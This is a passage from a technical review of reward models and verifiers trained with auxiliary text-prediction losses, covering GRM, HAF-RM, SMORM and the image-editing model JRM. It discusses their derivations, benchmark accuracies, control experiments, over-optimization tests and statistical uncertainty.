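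This supports Cobbe and colleagues, with two reservations. The score comes from the language-model head, so training on text could improve it through that head as well as through the hidden states. And even with its text loss, the version that answers immediately was only comparable to or slightly better than an ordinary classifier trained without one. The text loss clearly helped the Yes/No design, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it would also help the classifier.

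Other researchers dropped the text loss, usually without testing the effect. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a language model to output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step of a solution. They kept the dropout and still started from a model trained on solutions, but the objective they describe includes only the label. Their system got 14.8% of GSM8K answers wrong, against 45.0% for the 175-billion-parameter system of Cobbe and colleagues. This comparison doesn't show that the text loss was useless, because their newer base model got only 22.3% wrong with a majority vote and no verifier.

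Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman worked on both the original verifier and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), whose verifiers follow the 2021 design but omit dropout and the text loss. The 2023 paper's appendix lists these omissions among a few "subtle differences" and gives no specific reason for them, noting only that performance was not sensitive to most other settings. Hosseini and colleagues instead used direct preference optimization, which keeps the verifier close to a reference model that can write solutions, and they treat this closeness as a substitute for the text loss. Their verifiers beat ones in the style of Cobbe and colleagues, but they changed the whole objective and used LoRA, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the text loss.

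By 2025, verifiers were commonly trained without a loss for predicting solution text. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes reward models for reasoning as typically binary classifiers. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are usually trained with a loss only on the token at the end of each step. The reward models in *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use several tools, likewise learn only from special scoring tokens. The extra compute may be part of the reason, since an equal mix of language and verifier data doubles the number of training examples.

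Later verifiers that use text mostly write it when scoring. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trains its verifier on 1,000 written checks of solutions, and *AgentV-RL* (2026) gives its verifier a reward of 1 when its verdict is right and −1 when it is wrong. With a 4-billion-parameter model choosing among 128 solutions, *AgentV-RL* reached 93.3% on GSM8K. It also excludes the output of code the verifier runs from training, so that the verifier doesn't memorize it, whereas the 2021 verifier was trained on every human solution 100 times.

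*VRPO* (2025) is closer to the original idea. It adds text-based losses to a value model, a network that estimates future reward during reinforcement learning and doesn't need to generate text. On maths problems with deliberately unreliable rewards, applying these losses to the 80% of tokens with the highest uncertainty gave an average accuracy of 42.4%, against 39.5% for the standard text loss. Both results used a text loss, so they don't show how much adding one helps.

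## A reward model regularized by generating responses

While the builders of maths verifiers were dropping the text loss, researchers working with preference pairs adopted it for a different purpose. Rui Yang and colleagues presented GRM at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. In its standard version, GRM learns to predict the text of the preferred response, and this text loss is meant to protect the pretrained features from the ranking loss. GRM involves no critiques, but its experiments include a comparison using text unrelated to the responses, which the work on maths verifiers lacked.

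### Three text losses

GRM's default text weight α is 0.01, and its default scalar head has two linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them. A variant with a single linear layer works better with α = 0.001.

Yang and colleagues tried three text losses. In the formulas below, p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that the language-model head gives to the whole preferred response and the whole rejected response, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. As before, σ turns a gap into a probability, and β is 0.1.

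- DPO: −log σ(β × [log p(A)/p₀(A) − log p(B)/p₀(B)])
- DPO without a reference model: −log σ(β × [log p(A) − log p(B)])
- SFT: −log σ(β × log p(A))

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss falls when the network raises the probability of A by more than that of B, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model (the reference model). Without the reference model, the loss compares raw probabilities, which are lower for longer responses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good examples, and its loss ignores the rejected response.

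Some invented numbers for the egg answers show how these losses differ. Suppose the starting model gives A a log probability of −20 and B one of −18. At the start of training, the DPO loss is 0.69, the version without a reference is 0.80 and the SFT loss is 2.13. Suppose the ranking loss then damages the backbone and both log probabilities fall by 20. Both DPO losses stay the same, because the difference between A and B hasn't changed, but the SFT loss rises to 4.02. Only the SFT loss penalizes a network for losing its ability to predict text, so SFT should work best if the purpose is to preserve that ability.

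### The adversarial derivation

Yang and colleagues arrive at these losses by imagining an adversary. Suppose that, for any reward model, someone trains a policy to exploit its scores. A robust reward model should rank the labeled pairs correctly and also leave that policy little to gain:

minimize: ranking loss + γ × (the most that the policy can gain)

The constant γ sets how much the adversary matters. The policy's gain is its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, so moving far from the reference model is costly. The best policy under these terms has a known formula:

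π*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(score of y / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives the two egg answers equal probability, their scores are 1.2 and 0.4, and β is 1 for simplicity, the best policy writes A 69% of the time. That is also the Bradley-Terry probability for the same scores, which is no coincidence. Solving the formula for the score gives

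score of y = β × [log π*(y) − log p₀(y) + log Z]

and when one response's score is subtracted from another's, log Z cancels. The ranking loss, written in terms of π*, is therefore the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues split the ranking loss into shares of 1 − α and α and rewrite the second share this way, which produces the DPO term.

The SFT term comes from the adversary. The most that the policy can gain is β log Z. Adding 10 to every score would raise this by 10 without changing any ranking, so the derivation needs a fixed zero point. Yang and colleagues assume a "calibration policy" whose responses score zero on average. Averaging the score formula over those responses gives

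β log Z = −β × average of [log π*(y) − log p₀(y)]

The reference model is fixed, so the adversary's gain shrinks as π* gives the calibration responses a higher probability. If those responses are the preferred ones in the training data, this becomes an SFT loss on the preferred responses. In their talk slides, Yang and colleagues describe the DPO term as implicit reward learning and the SFT term as training against an adversarial policy.

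In the derivation, the scores completely determine π*, so a loss on the text of π* is a loss on the scores. GRM replaces π* with its language-model head, which is connected to the scores only through the shared backbone, so its probabilities need not agree with them. GRM also uses one text term at a time, with a freely chosen weight, and no term in its loss makes the preferred responses score zero on average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they relaxed the link between the scores and π*, but argue that the shared parameters still capture some of the correlation.

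They also considered a version that follows the derivation more closely, dropping the language-model head and penalizing the scores directly. That version is impractical because it requires computing Z, a sum over every response the reference model could write. The derivation is therefore a reasonable source of ideas for text losses, but it doesn't prove that GRM resists exploitation.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

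The main experiments use gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter chat model, and Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. Yang and colleagues trained with LoRA for two epochs on either 40,000 or 400,000 pairs. They measured accuracy on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same source and on the unfamiliar prompts of HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Reward model | Held-out pairs, 40K | HHH-Alignment, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K | Held-out pairs, 400K | HHH-Alignment, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K |
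|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking-only baseline | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Average of three ranking-only models | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM with DPO | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 73.8% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| GRM with DPO, no reference | 71.4% | 76.6% | 72.1% | 73.9% | 79.7% | 73.0% |
| GRM with SFT | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

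On HHH-Alignment, GRM with SFT trained on 40,000 pairs does better than the baseline trained on 400,000. On held-out pairs from the training source, it does slightly worse than that baseline. The three text losses perform about equally at 400,000 pairs. At 40,000, SFT does better than both DPO losses, and it beats ordinary DPO by 7.1 points on HHH-Alignment.

The baseline's scalar head is a single linear layer and the default GRM's has two layers, so the table compares two changes at once. Two other results suggest that the head isn't responsible for the gain. When Yang and colleagues varied α for GRM, accuracy on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench was lower at α = 0 than at small positive values. The single-layer variant of GRM also beats the baseline by several points on RewardBench.

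Protecting the features isn't enough, because the frozen-backbone classifier barely improves with more data. On held-out pairs from the training source, it goes from 62.2% with 8,000 training pairs to 63.8% with 400,000, while the fine-tuned baseline goes from 66.1% to 72.1%. GRM is meant to combine the stability of the frozen model with the learning of the fine-tuned one, and with 8,000 pairs it does. It reaches 69.0% on the held-out pairs, 71.9% on HHH-Alignment and 69.8% on MT-Bench, better than either alternative on all three tests.

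For RewardBench, Yang and colleagues also trained a larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. With the single-layer head and the SFT loss, GRM raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 pairs and from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000. About 60% of the ten-point gain in the smaller setting comes from the reasoning questions, one of four categories, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Accuracy in that category varied widely with the training method. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions by softening the labels, raised it to 79.7% without any text loss. Adding a margin, which demands a wider gap between some pairs of scores, lowered it to 43.6%. GRM still beat label smoothing by about six points on the overall average, but simpler protections against overfitting could probably provide part of its gain.

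The largest test trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a reward model that another group had trained on the same data from the same starting model. The comparison is informative because it doesn't rely on LoRA, but the baseline isn't the same training run with α set to zero, so differences in training settings could account for some of the 2.3-point gap.

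These results are from 2024, and Yang and colleagues note that they couldn't test models above 10 billion parameters. Later single-score reward models have overtaken GRM. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork group scored 93.1% on RewardBench. It also compares models on RM-Bench, which has a hard category where the better response is concise and the worse one is detailed. The 8-billion-parameter GRM with the SFT loss scored 48.6% there, no better than guessing. Most of the other single-score models scored between 44% and 53%, so GRM isn't unusually bad, but its text loss evidently didn't remove the preference for detailed answers. Training on response text couldn't be expected to remove it, because nothing in a long preferred response indicates that its length is irrelevant.

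### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and label noise

Yang and colleagues tested over-optimization with the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, labeled 20,000 pairs. They trained each reward model on those labels and optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy against it.

In the best-of-n experiments, n ranged from 1 to 405. Beyond about 150 responses per prompt, the gold scores of the responses selected by some ranking-only models levelled off or fell, although the models' own scores kept rising. The gold scores of GRM's selections rose throughout. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, GRM's selections ended with an average gold score of 1.5, against 0.5 for the baseline.

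Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the reward models. The experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm) with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Gold scores fell early in training with the baselines but rose with GRM. In one sample, a policy trained against the lowest score from three reward models answered a question about flying a kite by repeating the same few words. GPT-4o compared the final policies on 100 prompts. The policy trained with GRM won 68% to 27% against the one trained with the baseline when the reward models had 2 billion parameters, and 73% to 21% when they had 7 billion, with the rest tied.

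Yang and colleagues also flipped 25% of the preference labels at random. Most of the other reward models then over-optimized more severely, but GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards. Flipping a label changes GRM's text target as well as its ranking target, so GRM learned to predict the worse response in a quarter of the pairs. This is weak evidence that the text loss doesn't need good responses as targets, because three quarters of the targets were still the better response.

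### Does the text have to be the preferred response?

Yang and colleagues call the text loss a regularizer, meaning that it restrains training rather than adding new information. The larger gains on unfamiliar data support this. With 400,000 training pairs, the gain is 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.1 on held-out pairs from the training source.

Gains should also shrink as the training data grows, since a bigger dataset leaves less room for overfitting. They do shrink on RewardBench and on held-out pairs from the training source, where they fall from 2.9 points with 8,000 training pairs to 2.7 with 40,000 and 1.1 with 400,000. The evidence is mixed on HHH-Alignment, where the gain is 6.8 points with 8,000 pairs, 8.4 with 40,000 and 6.4 with 400,000, and on MT-Bench, which follows the same pattern.

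Another explanation to exclude is that the SFT loss teaches preferences. It trains only on the preferred response, so it uses the preference label a second time. A backbone that learns to produce preferred responses may come to represent similar text differently from rejected text, and the scalar head could use that difference.

The ranking of the three text losses is evidence against this. Both DPO losses use the label more directly than SFT does, because they train the language-model head to favor A over B, yet they did worse than SFT when data was scarce. SFT is also the only one of the three that penalizes a general loss of text-prediction ability. Yang and colleagues instead attribute SFT's advantage to the DPO term deriving from the ranking loss and the SFT term from the adversary. Razin and colleagues found that rewards taken from a language model's own probabilities generalize poorly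 to paraphrases, which is another reason to doubt that the DPO loss adds much.

Yang and colleagues tested two alternatives to predicting the preferred response. In one, the language-model head learned to predict text from RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, scientific papers and books, using as many samples as there were preference pairs. The other simplifies the version of their objective that has no language-model head. It adds a loss of −log σ(score of the preferred response), which uses the label again without any text. It also leaves out Z and therefore the adversary, so it doesn't test the full adversarial objective. The table gives the accuracy for each and, in brackets, the share of GRM's gain.

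| Added loss | Held-out pairs, 40K | HHH-Alignment, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K | Held-out pairs, 400K | HHH-Alignment, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the preferred response (GRM) | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Predict unrelated text | 70.8% (74%) | 74.5% (50%) | 72.9% (97%) | 73.0% (82%) | 79.2% (91%) | 74.3% (141%) |
| Raise the preferred response's score | 69.5% (26%) | 70.0% (−4%) | 69.6% (13%) | 71.7% (−36%) | 75.0% (25%) | 70.7% (−23%) |

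Unrelated text recovers most of the gain in five of the six comparisons. Web pages and books don't evaluate the responses, describe them or carry the preference label, so this result is hard to explain unless preserving the pretrained features helps a good deal by itself. Some of the shares rest on small gains. On MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs, for example, the 141% comes from a gain of 3.1 points with unrelated text against 2.2. The overall pattern is still clear, and reusing the label without text adds little or nothing.

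The exception is HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, where unrelated text recovers only half of the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that responses help more because they match the prompts and answers the reward model has to judge. A text loss on responses would then protect the features that the ranking loss is most likely to damage. The preference label could also account for the difference. So could the value of α, if they tuned it for responses and not for web pages.

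Training the language-model head on the rejected response would help decide between these explanations. Rejected responses answer the same prompts in much the same style, but predicting them doesn't favor the labeler's choice. If they worked as well as preferred responses, the match with the data would explain the difference. If they worked no better than web pages, the label would be the more likely cause. Yang and colleagues don't report this control. Their DPO losses include the rejected response, but only to make it less probable relative to the preferred one.

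### A rerun with worse results

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained GRM while developing a rival method, SMORM, and got less favorable results. They used the 2-billion-parameter model with 40,000 pairs and tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the text loss. GRM's average accuracy on RewardBench ranged from about 45% to 65%, below the ranking-only baseline at every weight. They conclude that predicting the next token conflicts with ranking responses and makes training unstable.

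Three of those four weights are in the range where Yang and colleagues had already found worse accuracy on unfamiliar data. The result at 0.01 does contradict theirs, because 0.01 is GRM's default and beat the baseline on RewardBench by 2.3 points with the two-layer head in the original experiments. Zhang and colleagues also include the original, favorable RewardBench figures in their main comparison, so their paper contains both results. They say they followed GRM's implementation strictly, but they list half the original learning rate. They didn't measure whether the gradients of the two losses conflict. If next-token prediction generally conflicted badly with ranking, the RedPajama text should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose.

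Their HHH-Alignment results also differ from the original. With 40,000 pairs, the baseline figures match those of Yang and colleagues, but GRM scores 75.1% instead of 78.7%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. With the lower score, GRM's gain would be 4.8 points instead of 8.4, and unrelated text, which scores 74.5%, would recover 88% of the gain instead of half. The one comparison in which response text clearly beats web pages may therefore depend on a lucky run.

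The over-optimization results also differ. When Zhang and colleagues used a setup like the original, GRM's gold score under PPO rose quickly and then fell, much as the baseline's did. In best-of-n selection with the smaller model, it rose slowly and levelled off. They then ran a harder test, training the reward models on a different dataset from the one that supplied the policy's prompts. With the smaller model, GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell in best-of-n selection as n grew. With the 7-billion-parameter model, neither GRM nor the baseline showed clear over-optimization. Both papers compare a new method with older ones, which could bias their accounts of GRM in different directions. Together, their results support the claim that the text loss delays over-optimization in some settings, but not that it prevents it.

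SMORM replaces the text loss with a loss on numbers. A second output head learns to predict ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the model improves even when it scores with the ordinary scalar head alone. That version reaches 83.2% on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 pairs, 9.8 points above the baseline, and 77.4% with 40,000 pairs. The second figure is lower than the one Yang and colleagues reported for GRM. SMORM also has more data, since it trains on extra responses rated by human annotators and GRM uses only the preference pairs. Richer judgments can evidently improve a scalar head through an auxiliary loss without any text, which was one of the rival explanations for a gain from critiques.

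### HAF-RM: a policy loss instead of a text-preserving one

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) use a similar design in *HAF-RM*. Their reward model also keeps its language-model head and trains it jointly with the reward head, with the DPO loss as its only text loss. They multiply that loss by 0.2 and leave the ranking loss at full weight, which corresponds to α = 0.17. They argue that a policy and a reward model both need to represent what people prefer, so training the backbone for both jobs supplies more supervision. They also claim that the DPO loss regularizes the model by keeping its internal representation from degrading.

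They trained a separate reward model on each of five preference datasets, which range from about 8,700 to 47,600 pairs, and averaged the accuracies. The DPO-only model has no scalar head and uses the probability of a response as its score.

| Starting model | Ranking loss only | DPO loss only | Both (HAF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 69.5% | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained only | 67.1% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
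| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.2% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

The comparison on Phi-2 is the fairest. For the Mistral models, Liu and colleagues trained HAF with three times the learning rate of the ranking-only baseline, so the baseline may have learned too slowly. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the DPO loss alone achieves more than 80% of HAF's gain over the ranking loss, which suggests that much of the improvement on familiar data comes from learning the preferences in a second way.

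On unfamiliar data the DPO-only models did far worse than the others, and many of their results were close to chance. HAF kept most of the scalar model's ability to generalize. On other datasets of the same broad type, it beat the ranking-only baseline by 0.9 to 2.3 points on average, less than on its training data. GRM's advantage, by contrast, was larger on unfamiliar data, as a regularizer's should be. On matching parts of RewardBench, HAF's advantage was larger for the Mistral models, at 6.8 and 7.8 points, but one of the five training datasets accounts for more than four fifths of the 7.8. For Phi-2 the paper gives an average advantage of 8.35 points, but that is the sum of the five differences, and the average is 1.67.

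Other results fit poorly with the claim of regularization. Liu and colleagues found that adding the policy loss made the model reach the same ranking loss in a fraction of the time, but it also overfitted sooner, so they had to stop training early. A regularizer would normally delay overfitting. Their mathematical argument for the claim starts from the observation that joint training yields a better policy than attaching a language-model head to a backbone trained only for ranking. This is close to true by definition, because only the joint model was trained as a policy. To conclude that joint training also yields better hidden states, they need several assumptions and a large enough value for a constant they don't specify.

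Liu and colleagues also found that HAF's scalar head gives higher scores to responses from its own language-model head than an independently trained reward model does. They took this as evidence that the two heads share preferences. This could also be a weakness, since a reward model that favors its own style would be easier for a similar policy to exploit.

HAF outperformed the ranking-only model under mild optimization. Liu and colleagues had Phi-2 write four responses to each prompt. HAF picked GPT-4-turbo's top-ranked response 33.8% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the ranking-only model and 25% for random choice. With eight responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 18.2%, 16.0% and 12.5%. After PPO on chat data, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with HAF, and its advantage grew as training continued. On safety data, HAF had a clear advantage only in the middle of training.

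HAF-RM's experiments include neither the SFT loss nor unrelated text, so they can't show whether preserving features contributes to its gain. The closest match in the other experiments, GRM's DPO variant, was the weakest version of GRM with 40,000 pairs. HAF-RM gives stronger evidence that a preference loss on the language-model head can help on familiar data than it does that predicting text protects the backbone.

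### Later uses and a rival account

Other researchers have since used GRM as a component. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trains its reward model with GRM's text loss and adds its own restrictions on the policy. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses a 3-billion-parameter GRM as the reward model for reinforcement learning and converts its scores to a range from 0 to 1. Both papers show that GRM is convenient, but neither isolates the effect of its text loss.

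*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) argues that losses like GRM's have limited scope because the model gets only one preference judgment for a whole response. The SFT loss applies to every token of the preferred response, but it treats tokens that contain errors the same as correct ones. A model trained on the egg answers would never learn that the words "ten minutes" were the problem.

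Over-optimization may also have a cause unrelated to generating text. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* attributes much of it to hidden states that vary too much in size, which produces extreme scores and overconfidence. After this was addressed in 8-billion-parameter reward models, reinforcement learning produced policies with 40% shorter responses and a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers. A text loss might keep the sizes consistent as a side effect, since the language-model head needs hidden states in roughly the range it was pretrained on. Comparing hidden-state sizes in GRM, its unrelated-text version and the ranking-only baseline would test this.

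## An image-editing reward model trained on critiques it does not write when scoring

Unlike GRM, which learns from text that contains no evaluation, Joint Reward Modeling (JRM), the image-editing model described earlier, learns to write critiques during training but does not write them when scoring. JRM appears to be the only published scalar reward model that uses critiques this way, so its experiments provide most of the direct evidence on whether the critiques' content matters. The paper has circulated under two subtitles, *Teaching Reward Models to Judge Like Experts* and *Internalizing Chain-of-Thought for Efficient Visual Reward Models*. Yang and colleagues compare the model to an expert who at first reasons through every case and later judges at a glance.

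An image-editing model takes a picture and an instruction, such as "Replace the dog with a rabbit", and produces a new picture. The edit can fail by leaving the dog in place, giving the rabbit five legs, or changing the garden behind it.

### From human grades to written critiques

JRM uses preference data collected for an earlier reward model. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 9,557 image-instruction pairs and generated 12 edits for each with six editing models. Trained annotators graded seven of the 12 from 1 to 4, separately for instruction following and visual quality. Their agreement was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality.

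The grades yielded more than 200,000 preference pairs. Seven edits can form 21 pairs, so 9,557 sets of seven, about 67,000 graded edits in all, can form 200,697. The dataset therefore probably includes almost every possible pair within each set. Training on all of them uses each edit in about six pairs per pass, which makes it easier for the network to memorize particular images.

GPT-5 then wrote critiques justifying these grades. For instruction following, it received the original image, the edited image, the instruction and the grade, and had to draw a box around each edited region and refer to the boxes in its critique. For visual quality, it received only the edited image and the grade, with a prompt to ignore the instruction.

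The prompts also told GPT-5 what to find. For a visual-quality grade of 3, GPT-5 had to name a specific minor flaw, such as "slight noise in shadow", whether or not it could see one, so some critiques may describe flaws that don't exist. Where the annotators disagreed about an edit, GPT-5 had to defend whichever grade the dataset contained.

The feedback prompt for JRM's language-model head asks for box coordinates and then reasoning, so the network presumably learned to write both. The boxes could matter as much as the words, because locating an edit is a visual skill that could improve the score even without the critique's verdict.

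### How JRM computes a score

The backbone is Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters. The scalar head reads the special token at the end of the input and has two outputs, one for instruction following and one for visual quality.

JRM takes its ranking loss from Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, a model of human preferences among generated images. Instead of one fixed score r, the head predicts a bell curve of possible scores with a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability that a judge prefers A is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, averaged over both curves:

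P(A over B) = average of 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), with r_A and r_B drawn from their curves

The egg answers have mean scores of 1.2 and 0.4. With no spread, the probability that the labeler chooses A is 0.69, as before. If both scores have a spread of 2, it falls to about 0.60. The loss then rises from 0.37 to 0.52 if the labeler chose A, and falls from 1.17 to 0.90 if the labeler chose B. Widening the spread on hard cases lowers the penalty for a surprising label, which limits the damage from labeling errors.

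Besides the position of the critique and whether the text loss is a sum or an average, two other details of training are unclear. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they combine the two outputs into one score. Wu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this in their own model, and averaging worked best. The JRM paper also counts one critique target per preference pair, although each pair contains two edits, so the network may have trained on a critique of both edits or of only one.

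The reported compute is also puzzling. Ten epochs over 200,000 pairs in 40 to 50 GPU hours would require each GPU to process about 12 pairs a second, which is very fast for a network of this size. The figure may refer to hours on the whole eight-GPU machine.

### Accuracy on two benchmarks

Two benchmarks are called EditReward-Bench. Wu and colleagues built one, and *EditScore* introduced the other. JRM must have used the second, because the JRM paper's figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 match it. For that benchmark, pairs of experts discussed and ranked five edits of the same image, with ties allowed. The rankings yielded 3,072 pairwise comparisons, of which 1,238 concern overall quality. JRM's main result is its accuracy on those 1,238.

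The other benchmark is the image-editing part of MMRB2, described in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025). It has 1,000 pairs, on which human annotators agreed 96.3% of the time. The pairs are hard for AI judges because Hu and colleagues first discarded candidates on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine AI judges matched.

| Model | EditReward-Bench (overall) | MMRB2 (image editing) |
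|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, scoring each edit separately | 75.5% | 61.9% |
| EditScore, 8 billion parameters | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| EditReward | 79.2% | 65.7% |
| JRM's ranking-only baseline | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| JRM | 85.1% | 69.3% |

JRM's leads of 9.6 and 7.4 points over GPT-5, which Yang and colleagues emphasize, apply only when GPT-5 scores one edit at a time. When Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5 both edits together, it picked the better one 73.8% of the time, a higher accuracy than JRM's. GPT-5 was also one of the nine judges used to discard easy pairs, which lowers its accuracy on the remaining pairs.

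Every gain is measured against the ranking-only baseline, which is no more accurate than EditReward, even though EditReward uses an older backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and trained for two epochs instead of ten. Before any preference training, the baseline's newer backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged image edits better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B in tests by Hu and colleagues (61.7% against 57.1%). The baseline may have overfitted during its ten epochs, in which case any regularizer could have improved it. Differences in the training recipes could also explain the result, and Yang and colleagues don't report the baseline's accuracy after fewer epochs.

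They also trained JRM on the older backbone for a fairer comparison with EditReward. This version scored 83.7% on EditReward-Bench and 68.4% on MMRB2, 4.5 and 2.7 points above EditReward. The two models still differ in their training recipes, and there is no version of JRM on that backbone with α = 0, so the text loss may account for only part of the difference.

The benchmarks also share sources with the training data. The data from Wu and colleagues include 606 instructions from GEdit-Bench and 737 from ImgEdit-Bench, two sets of editing tasks that *EditScore* also draws on for EditReward-Bench. Another set, Emu Edit, supplied more than half of the training instructions and some of the MMRB2 prompts. JRM may therefore have trained on graded edits of images that appear in the tests. The ranking-only baseline would have the same advantage, but JRM would also have trained on detailed text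 about those images. Yang and colleagues don't report checking for overlap.

### Accuracy at different text weights

Yang and colleagues trained JRM with five text weights and kept the other settings fixed. The table also gives the equivalent λ.

| α | λ | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 83.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84.3% | 68.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 85.1% | 69.3% |
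| 0.9 | 9 | 84.7% | 70.9% |

Setting α to 0.3 achieves 68% of the improvement at α = 0.7 on EditReward-Bench and 76% on MMRB2. EditReward-Bench accuracy peaks at 0.7 and MMRB2 accuracy at 0.9. The drop on EditReward-Bench from 0.7 to 0.9 is five pairs out of 1,238, so the choice between them hardly matters. Yang and colleagues don't mention a separate validation set for choosing α. If they chose it on these benchmarks, the reported accuracy is slightly optimistic.

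JRM works with a far larger text weight than GRM, whose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts fell at α = 0.1. This makes it more likely that JRM averages its text loss over tokens. With a summed loss and α = 0.9, the ranking loss would contribute only a few hundredths of a percent of the total, so an improvement in scores would be surprising.

Yang and colleagues take the steady improvement as a sign that the text does more than regularize. The sweep over α can't establish that, because a regularizer can also help more as its weight increases, until it becomes too strong. All five runs used the same kind of critique, so they show that the text loss helps, but not which property of the text is responsible.

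### The controls

The most useful experiment in the paper replaces the critiques with other text and keeps the images, preference labels and architecture unchanged. Besides the ranking-only baseline, there are three controls:

- **Captions.** GPT-5 briefly described both images and the main visible change, with instructions not to judge the edit.
- **Shuffled critiques.** Yang and colleagues assigned the original critiques to training samples at random.
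- **Critiques without the grade.** GPT-5 saw the images and the instruction but not the human grade. It still drew boxes and described what succeeded and failed.

The table shows the accuracy of each version and, in brackets, its share of the full method's gain.

| Training text | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ranking only) | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Shuffled critiques | 68.3% (−185%) | 59.2% (−146%) |
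| Captions | 82.3% (53%) | 67.1% (46%) |
| Critiques without the grade | 84.0% (81%) | 68.2% (73%) |
| Critiques justifying the grade (JRM) | 85.1% (100%) | 69.3% (100%) |

Text that contains no verdict recovers about half of the gain. Critiques written without the human grade recover three quarters or more, so the grade is not essential. Yang and colleagues conclude that JRM benefits mainly from evaluative text that matches the specific sample. The results fit that conclusion, but the differences that matter most for it are small.

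### How large are the gaps compared with chance?

A benchmark is a sample of possible pairs, and a different sample would give slightly different accuracies. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For JRM, this is 1.0 point on EditReward-Bench and 1.5 points on MMRB2. If two versions of the model had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.5 points on EditReward-Bench and 2.1 on MMRB2.

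Both versions judged the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise. Pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap. The gap's standard error is roughly √(d / n), where d is the share of pairs that only one version gets right and n is the number of pairs. Yang and colleagues don't report d, but if it were 10%, the standard error would be 0.9 points on EditReward-Bench and 1.0 on MMRB2.

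| Comparison | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| JRM over ranking only | 5.9 points (73 pairs) | 4.1 points (41 pairs) |
| Captions over ranking only | 3.1 points (38 pairs) | 1.9 points (19 pairs) |
| JRM over captions | 2.8 points (35 pairs) | 2.2 points (22 pairs) |
| Critiques without the grade over captions | 1.7 points (21 pairs) | 1.1 points (11 pairs) |
| JRM over critiques without the grade | 1.1 points (14 pairs) | 1.1 points (11 pairs) |
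| Standard error if d = 10% | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |

JRM's full gain is several standard errors on both benchmarks. The gap between captions and critiques written without the human grade is 1.9 standard errors on EditReward-Bench and 1.1 on MMRB2. This comparison best separates description from evaluation, because the captions were also written without the grade. The 1.1-point advantage of critiques written with the grade could easily be chance.

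The shares of gain are less certain than the gaps. Under the same assumption about d, the standard error of the captions' share is about 13 percentage points on EditReward-Bench and 21 on MMRB2. The share we describe as "about half" could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to four fifths on EditReward-Bench, and the range is wider on MMRB2.

Even these estimates are optimistic. Five ranked edits can produce up to ten pairs, so the 1,238 pairs on EditReward-Bench may come from as few as 124 rankings. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Accuracy could also vary between training runs. The five versions rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which is reassuring, but both benchmarks tested the same trained networks, so an unlucky training run with captions would lower both results.

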